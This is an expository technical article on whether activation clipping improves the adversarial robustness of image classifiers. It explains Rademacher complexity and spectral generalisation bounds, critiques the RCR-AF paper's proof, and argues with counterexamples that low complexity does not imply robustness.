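# Activation clipping, generalisation bounds and adversarial robustness in neural networks

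## What are activation clipping, generalisation bounds and adversarial robustness?

Activation clipping is a modification of a neural network that forces the input or output of each unit's activation function to stay within a fixed range. Some researchers argue that it makes the network harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets them wrong. The argument draws on statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a system that fits its training examples will also do well on new ones. It has three steps:

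1. Clipping lowers the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily the functions that the network could compute match random noise.
2. Lower Rademacher complexity improves generalisation, that is, performance on new data.
3. Robustness to small malicious changes is a form of generalisation, so it improves as well.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *RCR-AF*. Their Rademacher Complexity Reduction Activation Function (RCR-AF) is a clipped activation function that outperformed several standard ones in their robustness tests. They expect lower complexity to help because "model robustness constitutes a crucial aspect of generalization". A later paper by three of the four, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026), instead attributes similar gains to how sharply the activation function bends. The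 complexity argument is more ambitious because, if it holds, a theorem supports the gains.

### Layers, activation functions and clipping

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then passes every entry of the result through an activation function, a fixed curve σ. Without that curve the whole stack would collapse into a single matrix multiplication. One entry together with its activation function is a unit. A network with three weight matrices computes

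f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x))

where x is the input, for example the pixel values of a photograph, and f(x) is a list of scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights and normally leaves σ alone.

A very common activation function is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and lets positive ones through unchanged, however large they are. A capped ReLU puts a ceiling on it:

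min(max(x, 0), t)

The cap t is the largest value that the clipped unit can output. With t = 6, the inputs −2, 3 and 10 become 0, 3 and 6.

RCR-AF instead clips the input x to the range from −γ/α to γ/α, where α and γ are positive settings. It then applies the smooth curve (1/α) ln(1 + e^(−αx)) + x, which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Because this curve always rises, limiting the input also limits the output. The maximum output is γ/α plus the small amount (1/α) ln(1 + e^(−γ)), so raising α or lowering γ reduces it.

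### The generalisation gap and its bounds

Training error is the average loss on the examples that the network learned from. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the error is the share of wrong answers. Test error is the same average on examples from the same source that were not used in training, and it estimates the error on new data. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error. If a network gets no training images wrong and 5% of new images wrong, the gap is five percentage points.

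A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on that gap that holds with high probability. Many such bounds rest on a simple worry. If a class of functions is so flexible that some member of it would have fitted any pattern at all, then a good fit to the training data is no evidence that the network has picked up anything real. Rademacher complexity puts a number on the flexibility. For a sample z₁, …, zₙ and a class H of functions, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

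Rad(H) = (1/n) · E[ max over h in H of ( s₁h(z₁) + … + sₙh(zₙ) ) ]

Each sign sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and E is the average over all draws of the signs. For each draw, the maximum measures how well the best function in H matches the signs by being high where the sign is +1 and low where it is −1. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since H may be infinite.)

In an example with two training images, each function gives a classifier's loss on each image, so (0, 1) represents a classifier that is right about the first image and wrong about the second. The table shows the best score, (s₁h(z₁) + s₂h(z₂))/2, that each of three small classes can reach for each draw.

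| Signs | One classifier: (0, 1) | Two classifiers: (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Four classifiers: every pair of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −, + | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −, − | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (the complexity) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A class with only one function has complexity zero, because it cannot adapt to the signs. The class with every combination of losses has complexity 1/2, the maximum when losses lie between 0 and 1. Halving every value in the table's functions would also halve the complexities. This is the intuition for why clipping should help, since functions with smaller values can't match noise as strongly. But the cap is applied deep inside the network, so Yu and colleagues need a chain of inequalities to trace its effect to the output.

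The standard bound connects complexity with error. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, state it for bounded losses. For losses between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, with probability at least 1 − p, every function f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 Rad(L) + 3 √( ln(2/p) / 2n )

R(f), the test risk, is the expected loss on new data. Rₙ(f) is the average loss on the training data, and L is the class of loss functions that the network could produce. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative training sample. It is small: for CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, it is about 0.02, or two percentage points, when p = 0.01. The usefulness of the bound therefore depends almost entirely on the complexity. For a class that can produce every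 pattern of losses, twice the complexity is 1, so the upper bound on the error rate is at least 100% and is uninformative.

The bound covers every function in the class, including the worst one, which weakens the claim that lower complexity improves generalisation. Yin and colleagues note that Rademacher complexity matches the largest generalisation gap of any function in the class, up to constant factors and the sampling term. The trained network's gap may be far smaller, so lowering the bound does not necessarily reduce that gap.

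### Perturbations, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x, no larger than some budget ε, that turns a correct classification into a wrong one. The size of δ depends on the norm used. In the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel value. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Moving all 3,072 values in an image by the full amount gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. A common ℓ2 budget is only 0.5, but it allows the whole change to fall on one pixel, so a network that withstands one kind of attack may not withstand the other.

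*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such small changes can matter. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each shift raises the sum, and the total rise is ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the sum rises by about 96 times the average size of a weight, even though no single pixel has changed much.

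The same idea gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, an attack in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the network's loss L, and FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterative version. It starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly computes the gradient, takes a small step of the same kind, and moves any pixel value that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

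Adversarial training uses such an attack as a teacher. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

minimise over the weights: E[ max over δ of size at most ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label. In practice the training loop runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and goes on to the next batch. Their CIFAR-10 network, which trained against seven-step PGD, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Under FGSM the figure was 56.1%, under seven-step PGD 50.0%, and under twenty-step PGD 45.8%.

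Those last three numbers are all estimates of robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can test every perturbation, so the estimates come from attacks, which search for harmful ones and can miss some. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the estimate.

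Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-examined more than 50 published models and showed how much lower their robustness was than reported. They had found that PGD can overstate robustness because its step size is fixed and because the gradient of the usual loss vanishes when a network is extremely confident. When the gradient vanishes, the attack stalls even though harmful perturbations still exist, which is a form of gradient masking. For one published network, dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

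AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. In all but two cases, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

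AutoAttack remains the accepted test of adversarial robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists 98 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean test images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images.

### Margin and Lipschitz constant

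Two more quantities help measure how far an input is from a wrong answer. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the network is right, and an attack succeeds by pushing it below zero. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs; for a curve, it is the steepest slope.

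Suppose the margin at x is m, and the margin as a function of the input has Lipschitz constant K in the attacker's norm. A perturbation of size ε can then lower the margin by at most Kε, so any perturbation smaller than m/K is guaranteed to leave the decision unchanged. With m = 3 and K = 100, the protected radius is 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Multiplying every score by ten does not change this radius, because it multiplies both m and K by ten.

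A ReLU capped at any positive value t has Lipschitz constant 1, the same as an ordinary ReLU, because its slope between 0 and t is still 1. The cap limits how much a unit's output can change in total, but not how fast it changes between 0 and t. The cap may also shrink the margin by bringing the scores closer together.

### Two gaps and an accuracy

In the three-step argument, "generalisation" first means a gap and later means an accuracy. The standard bound limits the ordinary generalisation gap, R(f) − Rₙ(f), on unperturbed data. The robust generalisation gap is robust error on new data minus robust error on the training data. Yin and colleagues derive a bound of the same shape for it, but with the adversarial Rademacher complexity, which is computed from the losses after each input has been given its worst allowed perturbation. Robust accuracy is a level of performance, and it depends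 both on how well the network fits perturbed training data and on how much worse it performs on new data.

A classifier can have no gap between training and test accuracy, and none between clean and robust accuracy, and still be inaccurate. For example, one that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on 10% of both the training and test sets, because one image in ten is a cat in each. Its robust accuracy is also 10%, because no perturbation changes its output.

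Useful classifiers can also generalise well without being robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model with one weight per pixel, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, but 99% when FGSM could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. The model was about as simple as an image classifier can be, so excess complexity does not explain the failure.

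Robustness is a form of generalisation. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier "must generalize in a stronger sense". Adversarial examples can lie close to many ordinary images and still be so rare under the natural distribution that a test set almost never contains one, so a network with low test error can have any number of them. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, an adversarially trained network had a standard test accuracy of about 87% but a robust test accuracy of 47%, some 50 points below its robust accuracy on the training images. Most of its robust test error therefore came from the gap between robust training and test accuracy, to which the standard generalisation bound does not apply.

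Standard and robust test error can move in opposite directions during a single training run. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network past the point where most of the learning was over. Its robust test error, measured with ten-step PGD, rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4%, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. Over the same period, its standard test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

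## How does clipping tighten a generalisation bound?

A generalisation bound for a deep network depends on how large the signals inside the network can get, so clipping can tighten the bound by capping those signals. The bound also depends on how fast each layer's output can change when its input changes, which clipping does not reduce. Yu and colleagues confuse these two quantities in their proof for RCR-AF, which leads to the proof's most serious error.

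### The contraction lemma

The simplest tool for tracing an activation function's effect on complexity is the contraction lemma, which Ma (2022), in *Lecture Notes for Machine Learning Theory (CS229M/STATS214)*, calls Talagrand's lemma. Suppose that a function φ has Lipschitz constant κ. Applying φ to the output of every function in a class H then multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most κ:

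Rad(φ ∘ H) ≤ κ · Rad(H)

The reason is that φ can stretch the difference between a high value and a low one by a factor of κ at most.

The lemma explains why margins appear in so many bounds. Counting each answer as right or wrong gives a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Theorists therefore use the ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least a chosen value m, and a straight line in between. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/m, so the complexity of the losses is at most 1/m times the complexity of the margins. A network that is right by a wide margin therefore gets a smaller bound.

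The lemma gives the same bound for a ReLU with or without clipping, because it depends on the Lipschitz constant of φ, and a cap limits the ReLU's output without changing its Lipschitz constant of 1. For example, a class whose functions can produce every pattern of the values 0 and 10 on the sample has complexity 5. Capping the outputs at 0.1 turns these into patterns of 0 and 0.1 and reduces the complexity to 0.05, but the lemma guarantees only that it is at most 5.

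A proof that works for ordinary ReLUs can fail for capped ones. Ma derives two bounds for networks with one hidden layer. One grows with the square root of the number of hidden units. The other does not depend on that number, but its proof relies on the fact that doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. This lets one move scale from a unit's incoming weights to its outgoing weight without changing the network's output. A capped ReLU lacks this property, since a unit already at its cap gives the same output when its input doubles. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), the contraction lemma likewise does not apply directly to activation functions without the doubling property, so the proofs need an extra step that approximates a family of activation functions by a finite list.

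### The spectral bound

For deep networks, Yu and colleagues rely on a bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). Ma's notes present it in a simplified form. The bound uses two measurements of each layer's weight matrix Wᵢ. The operator norm kᵢ, or spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The weight norm bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the matrix's rows.

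Let c be the largest length (ℓ2 norm) of any input, and let the network have r layers, with activation functions that have slope at most 1 and pass through zero at zero. The spectral factor is

S = c · k₁k₂⋯kᵣ · ( (b₁/k₁)^(2/3) + … + (bᵣ/kᵣ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Apart from constants and logarithms that multiply S, and with high probability, every network in the class and every margin m > 0 satisfy

error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most m) + S/(m√n) + a small sampling term

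where n is again the number of training examples.

The product k₁k₂⋯kᵣ is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and in a deep network it outweighs every other factor in the bound. Twenty layers with k = 2 multiply the bound by about a million. A proof that uses only the norms of the weights cannot avoid this product, because Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the complexity of ReLU networks, and that limit grows in proportion to the same product.

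### Covering a network layer by layer

The cap does not appear in the formula for S, but it could enter through the proof, which uses covers. A cover of a class at radius ε is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one on the list. The distance between two functions is the root-mean-square difference between their outputs on the n training inputs. The covering number N(ε) is the length of the shortest such list.

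A short list means low complexity, since a finite number of functions can match random signs only so well. For functions with values between −1 and 1, Ma gives the simple version

Rad ≤ ε + √( 2 ln N(ε) / n )

The term ε bounds the error from replacing each function by its neighbour on the list, and the square root bounds the complexity of the list itself. Dudley's theorem refines this bound by combining lists at many radii. If ln N(ε) is about R/ε² for some constant R, the theorem gives a complexity of about √(R/n), apart from logarithmic factors.

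The proof builds a list for a network in four steps.

1. Cover one layer. Suppose that the layer's inputs have length at most c and its weight norm is b. Its output is a weighted sum of simple pieces, one for each entry of the weight matrix. Pick q of these pieces at random, with chances proportional to their weights, and average them. The expected squared error is at most (bc)²/q, so about (bc/ε)² picks are enough to get within ε. Each pick has 2dd′ possible outcomes, where d and d′ are the numbers of inputs and outputs and the 2 allows for either sign. The logarithm of the list's length is therefore about (bc/ε)² · ln(2dd′).

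2. Follow the error forward. Replacing layer i by a listed neighbour shifts its output by at most εᵢ. Each later layer can stretch the shift by its operator norm, and an activation function with slope at most 1 cannot stretch it further. In a network with three layers the total error is at most k₂k₃ε₁ + k₃ε₂ + ε₃.

3. Add up the lists. For every choice in layer 1 the proof makes a new list for layer 2, and so on. The lengths multiply, so their logarithms add.

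4. Divide the error budget. A small radius makes a layer's list long, and a large radius uses up more of the total error. For a fixed total ε, one chooses the εᵢ that make the combined list shortest.

The result of the last step depends on a single number for each layer:

Tᵢ = (largest input length of layer i) × bᵢ × (product of kⱼ over the later layers)

The logarithm of the combined list's length is then about (T₁^(2/3) + … + Tᵣ^(2/3))³ / ε², and the complexity is about S/√n with

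S = ( T₁^(2/3) + … + Tᵣ^(2/3) )^(3/2)

For an ordinary ReLU network, the only guaranteed bound on the length of layer i's input is c·k₁⋯kᵢ₋₁, the length of the network's input multiplied by the operator norms of all earlier layers. Substituting this bound into Tᵢ recovers the spectral factor as Bartlett and colleagues wrote it.

### Where the cap enters

A cap improves that guarantee. If each of d units outputs a value between 0 and t, the vector of outputs has length at most t√d, whatever the weights are. The length of the input to a later layer is therefore at most the smaller of t√d and the old limit. The rest of Tᵢ is unchanged, including the product of the later operator norms. That product measures how much an error can grow on its way to the output, and a capped ReLU still passes on small errors at full size when its input is between 0 and t.

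Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, state the covering argument in a general form. Their lemma has separate conditions on the norms of the hidden layers and on the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network that follows each layer. Capping the activations helps only with the first condition.

Suppose a network has three layers, each with k = 2 and b = 4. Its inputs have length 10, and each hidden layer has 64 ReLUs capped at t = 0.1. The cap limits the length of each hidden layer's output to 0.1 × √64 = 0.8.

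| Layer | Input length, no cap | Term T, no cap | Input length, cap 0.1 | Term T, cap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 | 10 | 160 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 × 4 × 2 = 160 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 4 × 2 = 6.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 × 4 × 1 = 160 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 4 × 1 = 3.2 |
| Spectral factor S | | 831 | | 208 |

The cap cuts the factor by three quarters, but the upper limit on the Lipschitz constant is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 with or without the cap. A capped network can reach this limit if each weight matrix has a 2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If the first entry of the input rises from 0 to 0.01, the signal grows to 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.08 at the output, without reaching the cap. The other entries of the input can be anything, so this can also happen at an input of length 10.

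Lowering the cap does not change the first layer's term, because that layer's input is the image, which is not clipped. S therefore cannot fall below 160, however low the cap. But the true complexity goes to zero with the cap, because all the outputs do, so the spectral bound is far too loose for very small caps.

A high cap has no effect on the bound. A cap of t = 6 limits the length to 48, but the weights already give limits of 20 and 40. The limit from clipping, t√d, also grows with the number of units d, so a cap of 0.1 limits the length to 10 in a layer of 10,000 units, compared with 0.8 in a layer of 64.

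### Margins and rescaling

The complexity term is S/(m√n), and the cap can lower the margin m as well as S. In the example, the vector of scores has length at most 80 without the cap and at most 1.6 with it. A margin cannot exceed √2 times that length, so the largest possible margin falls by a factor of fifty, from 113 to 2.3, while S falls by a factor of four. The cap tightens the bound only if the trained network's margins shrink by less than a factor of four.

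Neither version of the bound is informative here. The bound in Bartlett and colleagues' paper multiplies S by 72 · ln(2W) · ln(n), where W is the width of the widest layer and n is the number of training images. With W = 64 and n = 50,000, the multiplier is about 3,800. Even if every training image had the largest possible margin, the complexity term would be about 124 without the cap and 1,550 with it, both far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

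Bounds this loose can still be useful for comparing networks if the comparison includes the margin. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The two networks had similar distributions of margins. When the researchers divided the margins by the spectral factor and the size of the data, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller values. This is the expected result, because a network can't learn anything from random labels that helps it predict the labels of new data.

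Rescaling is another difficulty for the claim that a cap limits complexity. Because the uncapped three-layer network uses ReLU and has no offsets, we can divide its first weight matrix by 400 and multiply its last one by 400 without changing the function it computes. Its hidden signals, which could reach 40, now stay at or below 0.1, so a cap of 0.1 has no effect on them. The capped network can therefore compute everything the uncapped one could, and the spectral factor S is back at 831, with all three terms at 160 again. A cap restricts the network only if the weights after it are also limited. The activation function doesn't limit them, but training may, for example through a penalty on large weights.

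### The RCR-AF proof

Yu and colleagues start from the spectral bound in Ma's notes and argue that clipping reduces both measurements of each layer, kᵢ and bᵢ. They replace these with ζkᵢ and ηbᵢ, where ζ and η are at most 1, and conclude that the bound is strictly smaller and that it falls as α rises with γ fixed. The substitution is invalid for both measurements, but part of the conclusion can be justified another way.

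One ingredient of ζ is correct, because the clipped function does have a Lipschitz constant below 1. Before clipping, RCR-AF simplifies to the softplus function, (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx)), whose slope, 1/(1 + e^(−αx)), rises towards 1 as x grows. Clipping at x = γ/α stops the rise at 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), which is therefore the Lipschitz constant. With γ = 1 it would be 0.73, and two such activations would lower the Lipschitz limit of the three-layer network from 8 to about 4.3.

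But Yu and colleagues set γ to about 66.7 in all their experiments. At that value the slope is about 10⁻²⁹ below 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The slope limit also does not depend on α, the only setting they varied, so it cannot explain any difference between their RCR-AF networks.

#### A ratio of lengths is not a Lipschitz constant

The rest of ζ comes from the size of the clipped output. After clipping, the d values going into a layer's activation functions form a vector of length at most √d · γ/α. Yu and colleagues divide this by the length of the layer's input and treat the ratio as the layer's new operator norm.

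This would be legitimate for a matrix, because the ratio of output length to input length has the same maximum as the ratio of output change to input change. The two maxima agree because the difference between two outputs of a matrix is the output for the difference between the inputs. Clipping breaks that equivalence. Suppose a layer only clips two numbers to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. The input (10, 0.05) becomes (0.1, 0.05), and the ratio of lengths is about 0.011. Raising the second number by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01, so the ratio of changes is 1, about ninety times as large.

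The covering argument requires the ratio of changes, because it uses the operator norms of the later layers to limit how far an error can grow. The ratio of lengths depends on the input. For inputs small enough to avoid clipping, it can be as large as the old kᵢ, so its maximum over all inputs is kᵢ and the clipping factor disappears.

In the three-layer example, mistakenly applying the same substitution to the two hidden layers lowers their operator norms from 2 each to 0.08 and 1. The input lengths of layers 2 and 3 are still correct, at 0.8 each. But the first layer's term falls from 160 to 80, because a norm of 1 wrongly implies that layer 2 cannot stretch an error, and the spectral factor becomes 119 instead of 208. The Lipschitz limit becomes 0.16 instead of 8, so a robustness guarantee based on it would give a protected radius fifty times too large.

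#### A cover for one input is not a cover for the sample

For the factor η, Yu and colleagues count the possible outputs of a layer directly. If M is the largest output of a unit, every output vector lies in a d-dimensional box with sides of length M. A grid of at most (M√d/ε + 1)^d points, rounded up, comes within ε of every point in the box. The logarithm of this number, d · ln(M√d/ε + 1), can be much smaller than the figure from the weights, and they use the smaller of the two.

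The grid covers the outputs that a layer can give for one input, but a cover of the class has to account for the outputs on all n inputs together. Ma defines the distance between two functions over all n inputs, and so does *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025), which represents a function by the list of its values on the whole sample. For example, two points cover the possible outputs of a unit that outputs either 0 or M. But if the class can produce every pattern of 0 and M on n inputs, it has 2ⁿ distinguishable functions, and Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility.

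A grid for all n inputs has n·d coordinates, so the correct logarithm is n times larger than for one input. For layer 2 of the example, at radius 0.1, the logarithm is 141 for the one-input grid and about 9,200 for the cover built from the weights, so the proof would use 141. With 50,000 training images, the logarithm for the corrected grid is about 7 million, so the smaller valid value is the 9,200 from the weights, which doesn't depend on the grid. The corrected grid gives the smaller value only at radii below about 0.002.

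The factor η is also defective because it depends on the radius ε. Yu and colleagues define it through the ratio of the two logarithms, which changes with ε. In the example, η is about 0.12 at radius 0.1 and 0.017 at radius 0.01. Ma's derivation treats bᵢ as a constant, both when it divides the error budget among the layers and when it combines the radii through Dudley's theorem. The final formula contains no radius, so the η in Yu and colleagues' result has no definite value. A sound proof would have to carry the smaller of the two logarithms through both steps, and the resulting bound would not have the form of the spectral bound.

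#### What remains

Ma assumes that every layer outputs zero when its input is zero, and Bartlett and colleagues use the same assumption to limit the length of the signals. Softplus breaks this assumption because its value at zero is ln(2)/α. At α = 36, this is about 0.02 per unit, which adds at most about 0.15 to the length of a layer with 64 units. One can correct for this by carrying the extra term through the proof, and no correction is needed where the cap already limits the length.

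The other fault is that Yu and colleagues conclude that clipping controls the complexity itself, when they show, at most, that one upper limit is smaller than another. If one complexity is below 831/√n and another is below 208/√n, either could be the lower. To show that the clipped network has the lower complexity, they would need a lower limit for the unclipped network that exceeds the upper limit for the clipped one, and the paper gives no lower limit.

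A valid version of the result leaves every kᵢ and bᵢ unchanged and uses the cap only to limit the input lengths of the later layers. For fixed γ, RCR-AF's largest output falls as α rises, and the upper limit on complexity falls with it or stays the same. At α = 36, the setting with the best result under attack, the largest output is about 1.85. In the three-layer example, this would lower the spectral factor from 831 to 571, or about 31%. At α = 5, the largest output is about 13, and the cap would not affect the factor beyond the small correction for softplus. The Lipschitz limit stays at 8 in both cases.

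### Earlier and later bounds

The idea that bounded units help generalisation is much older than the ReLU. The networks of the 1990s mostly used squashing units such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose output stays within a fixed range. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...*, assumed only that the activation function was bounded and had a finite Lipschitz constant.

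Bartlett measured complexity by the fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points on which a class can produce every pattern of high and low values, where each value is at least g above or below a reference level. Suppose the hidden units have a range of width M and the absolute values of the output unit's weights add up to at most A. Bartlett proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the dimension of the whole network is at most a constant times (MA/g)² times that of its hidden units at a finer scale. This bound depends directly on the range, which the contraction lemma does not capture. But M is multiplied by A, so a network that doubles its output weights to make up for halving the range gains nothing from the narrower range.

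Two years later, Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, bounded the error of two-layer sigmoid networks in which the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most A. The probability of a mistake is at most an error estimate from the training data plus A³√(ln(D)/n), ignoring logarithmic factors in A and n, where D is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples. The bound does not depend on the number of units. For images with 3,072 values and 50,000 training examples, the added term exceeds 1 once A is above about 4, so this bound too is informative only for very small weights.

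Bartlett and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by asking whether an average measured on data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constant of the activation functions. Wei and Ma answered a version of that question with a bound that uses two measurements on the training data, the largest length of any hidden layer's output and the largest operator norm of any Jacobian between layers. A Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that describes how one layer responds to small changes in an earlier one. With these two measurements and the weight norms fixed, the bound grows polynomially with depth rather than exponentially.

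The standard theorem requires a class of functions chosen before anyone looks at the data, so it does not apply to a class defined by measurements on the training set. Wei and Ma avoided this problem by changing the loss. Their loss equals the original wherever the lengths and Jacobians stay within chosen limits, and rises smoothly to its maximum of 1 where they do not. Because it is never lower than the original loss, an upper bound on it also applies to the original.

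Clipping can affect both measurements. A cap directly lowers the measured lengths only if units reach it on training images. A unit at its cap also has slope zero, so it contributes nothing to the Jacobian, and the measured slopes can fall even though the worst-case Lipschitz constant stays the same. This supports clipping better than the spectral bound does, but the theorem does not yet cover clipped activations. Wei and Ma assume a smooth activation function, and a clipped one has a corner where clipping begins. They sketch a version for ReLU networks, but it becomes weak when some units' inputs lie close to the corner, as they do in practice.

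Wei and Ma also checked that their quantities change with a network's design. In a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, they multiplied each block's output length by the size of the matching Jacobian, added the products and divided by the margin. The largest values were far higher in a network trained without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Penalising large Jacobians directly also improved test performance, but they did not test a cap.

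After the spectral bound, Ma's notes give another bound that depends on the training data. It replaces the ordinary margin with the all-layer margin, which is the smallest combined perturbation, spread over all the layers, that changes the decision on an example. The bound on test error is then roughly the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, divided by √n and by the smallest all-layer margin on the training set. In Ma's summary, "robustness to perturbations in intermediate layers implies good generalization". Yu and colleagues' argument for RCR-AF needs the reverse implication, from generalisation to robustness.

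## Does low Rademacher complexity imply robustness?

Low Rademacher complexity does not imply robustness, although Yu and colleagues rely on this implication for RCR-AF. Even if clipping lowered a network's complexity as much as they claim, the network could still be as easy to fool as before. Robustness does not imply low complexity either, because a robust classifier can come from a class with the highest possible complexity. Some restrictions improve both, but they work by limiting how fast the scores can change relative to the margin, which clipping alone does not do.

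### What the standard bound leaves out

The standard bound concerns only unperturbed inputs. A classifier's outputs at nearby points that an attacker could reach affect the test risk R(f) only if the data source produces those points. The empirical Rademacher complexity depends only on the functions' values at the n sample inputs, so outputs elsewhere don't affect it. If we changed every function in a class to misclassify points right next to each image, and the source never produced those points, the complexity, training error and test error would all stay the same.

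In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a class whose Rademacher complexity on a sample is zero, even though some of its classifiers are not robust. They take m inputs far enough apart that the regions an attacker can reach from them don't overlap. For each way of choosing some of these inputs, the class has one classifier, which labels everything +1 except for a single point within the attacker's reach of each chosen input. No two classifiers share an exceptional point. All 2ᵐ classifiers label the m inputs +1, so the complexity on this sample is zero. If the correct labels are all +1, every classifier also has zero training error. Under attack, each classifier fails on exactly its chosen inputs, so robust accuracy ranges from 0 to 100% across the class, and the losses under attack have the maximum complexity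 of 1/2.

The class is also simple on every other sample, because its VC dimension, the largest number of points on which it can produce every pattern of labels, is at most 1. Its Rademacher complexity is therefore at most a constant times 1/√n. Montasser and colleagues extend the construction to an infinite class, again with VC dimension at most 1. They prove that a learning rule that must pick a classifier from this class cannot guarantee low robust error for every data source, however many training examples it gets, even when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. They also prove that, for every class with finite VC dimension, a rule that may return classifiers from outside the class can succeed.

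### Simple classifiers that are easy to fool

Less contrived classifiers can also be fragile. A class of two functions with losses between 0 and 1 has Rademacher complexity at most 1/(2√n) for n training examples, which is 0.0022 when n is 50,000. By the standard bound, the error on new data is then at most 2.6 percentage points above the training error with 99% probability, and most of this gap comes from the bound's sampling term.

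Both functions can still fail under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) describes a task in which the label y is +1 or −1 and each coordinate of the input equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. With 40,000 coordinates, the sum has mean 800y and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign gives the wrong label only about three times in 100,000. The sign of the sum of the first 20,000 coordinates is wrong about 0.2% of the time. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 1/2 can shift the first sum by 20,000 and the second by 10,000, which is enough to make both classifiers fail on practically every input.

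Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier does well under attack here. The attack lowers the score in favour of the right label by ½‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, but that score averages at most 0.02‖w‖₁ on clean inputs. (The paper has 0.01 instead of 0.02, which doesn't affect the argument.) For a classifier that adds up k coordinates, the robust accuracy is at most e^(−0.115k). With k = 100, the classifier is right on about 58% of clean inputs and on at most one in 100,000 under attack. A nonlinear classifier that rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding is robust.

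In another of Nakkiran's tasks, one coordinate contains the label as a very small signal, and the other coordinates encode the same label in a form that is hard to decode. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes no mistakes on clean data, and a class that contains only this classifier has Rademacher complexity zero. But an attacker can overwrite the small signal, so a robust classifier has to decode the label from the other coordinates, which takes time exponential in the number of coordinates.

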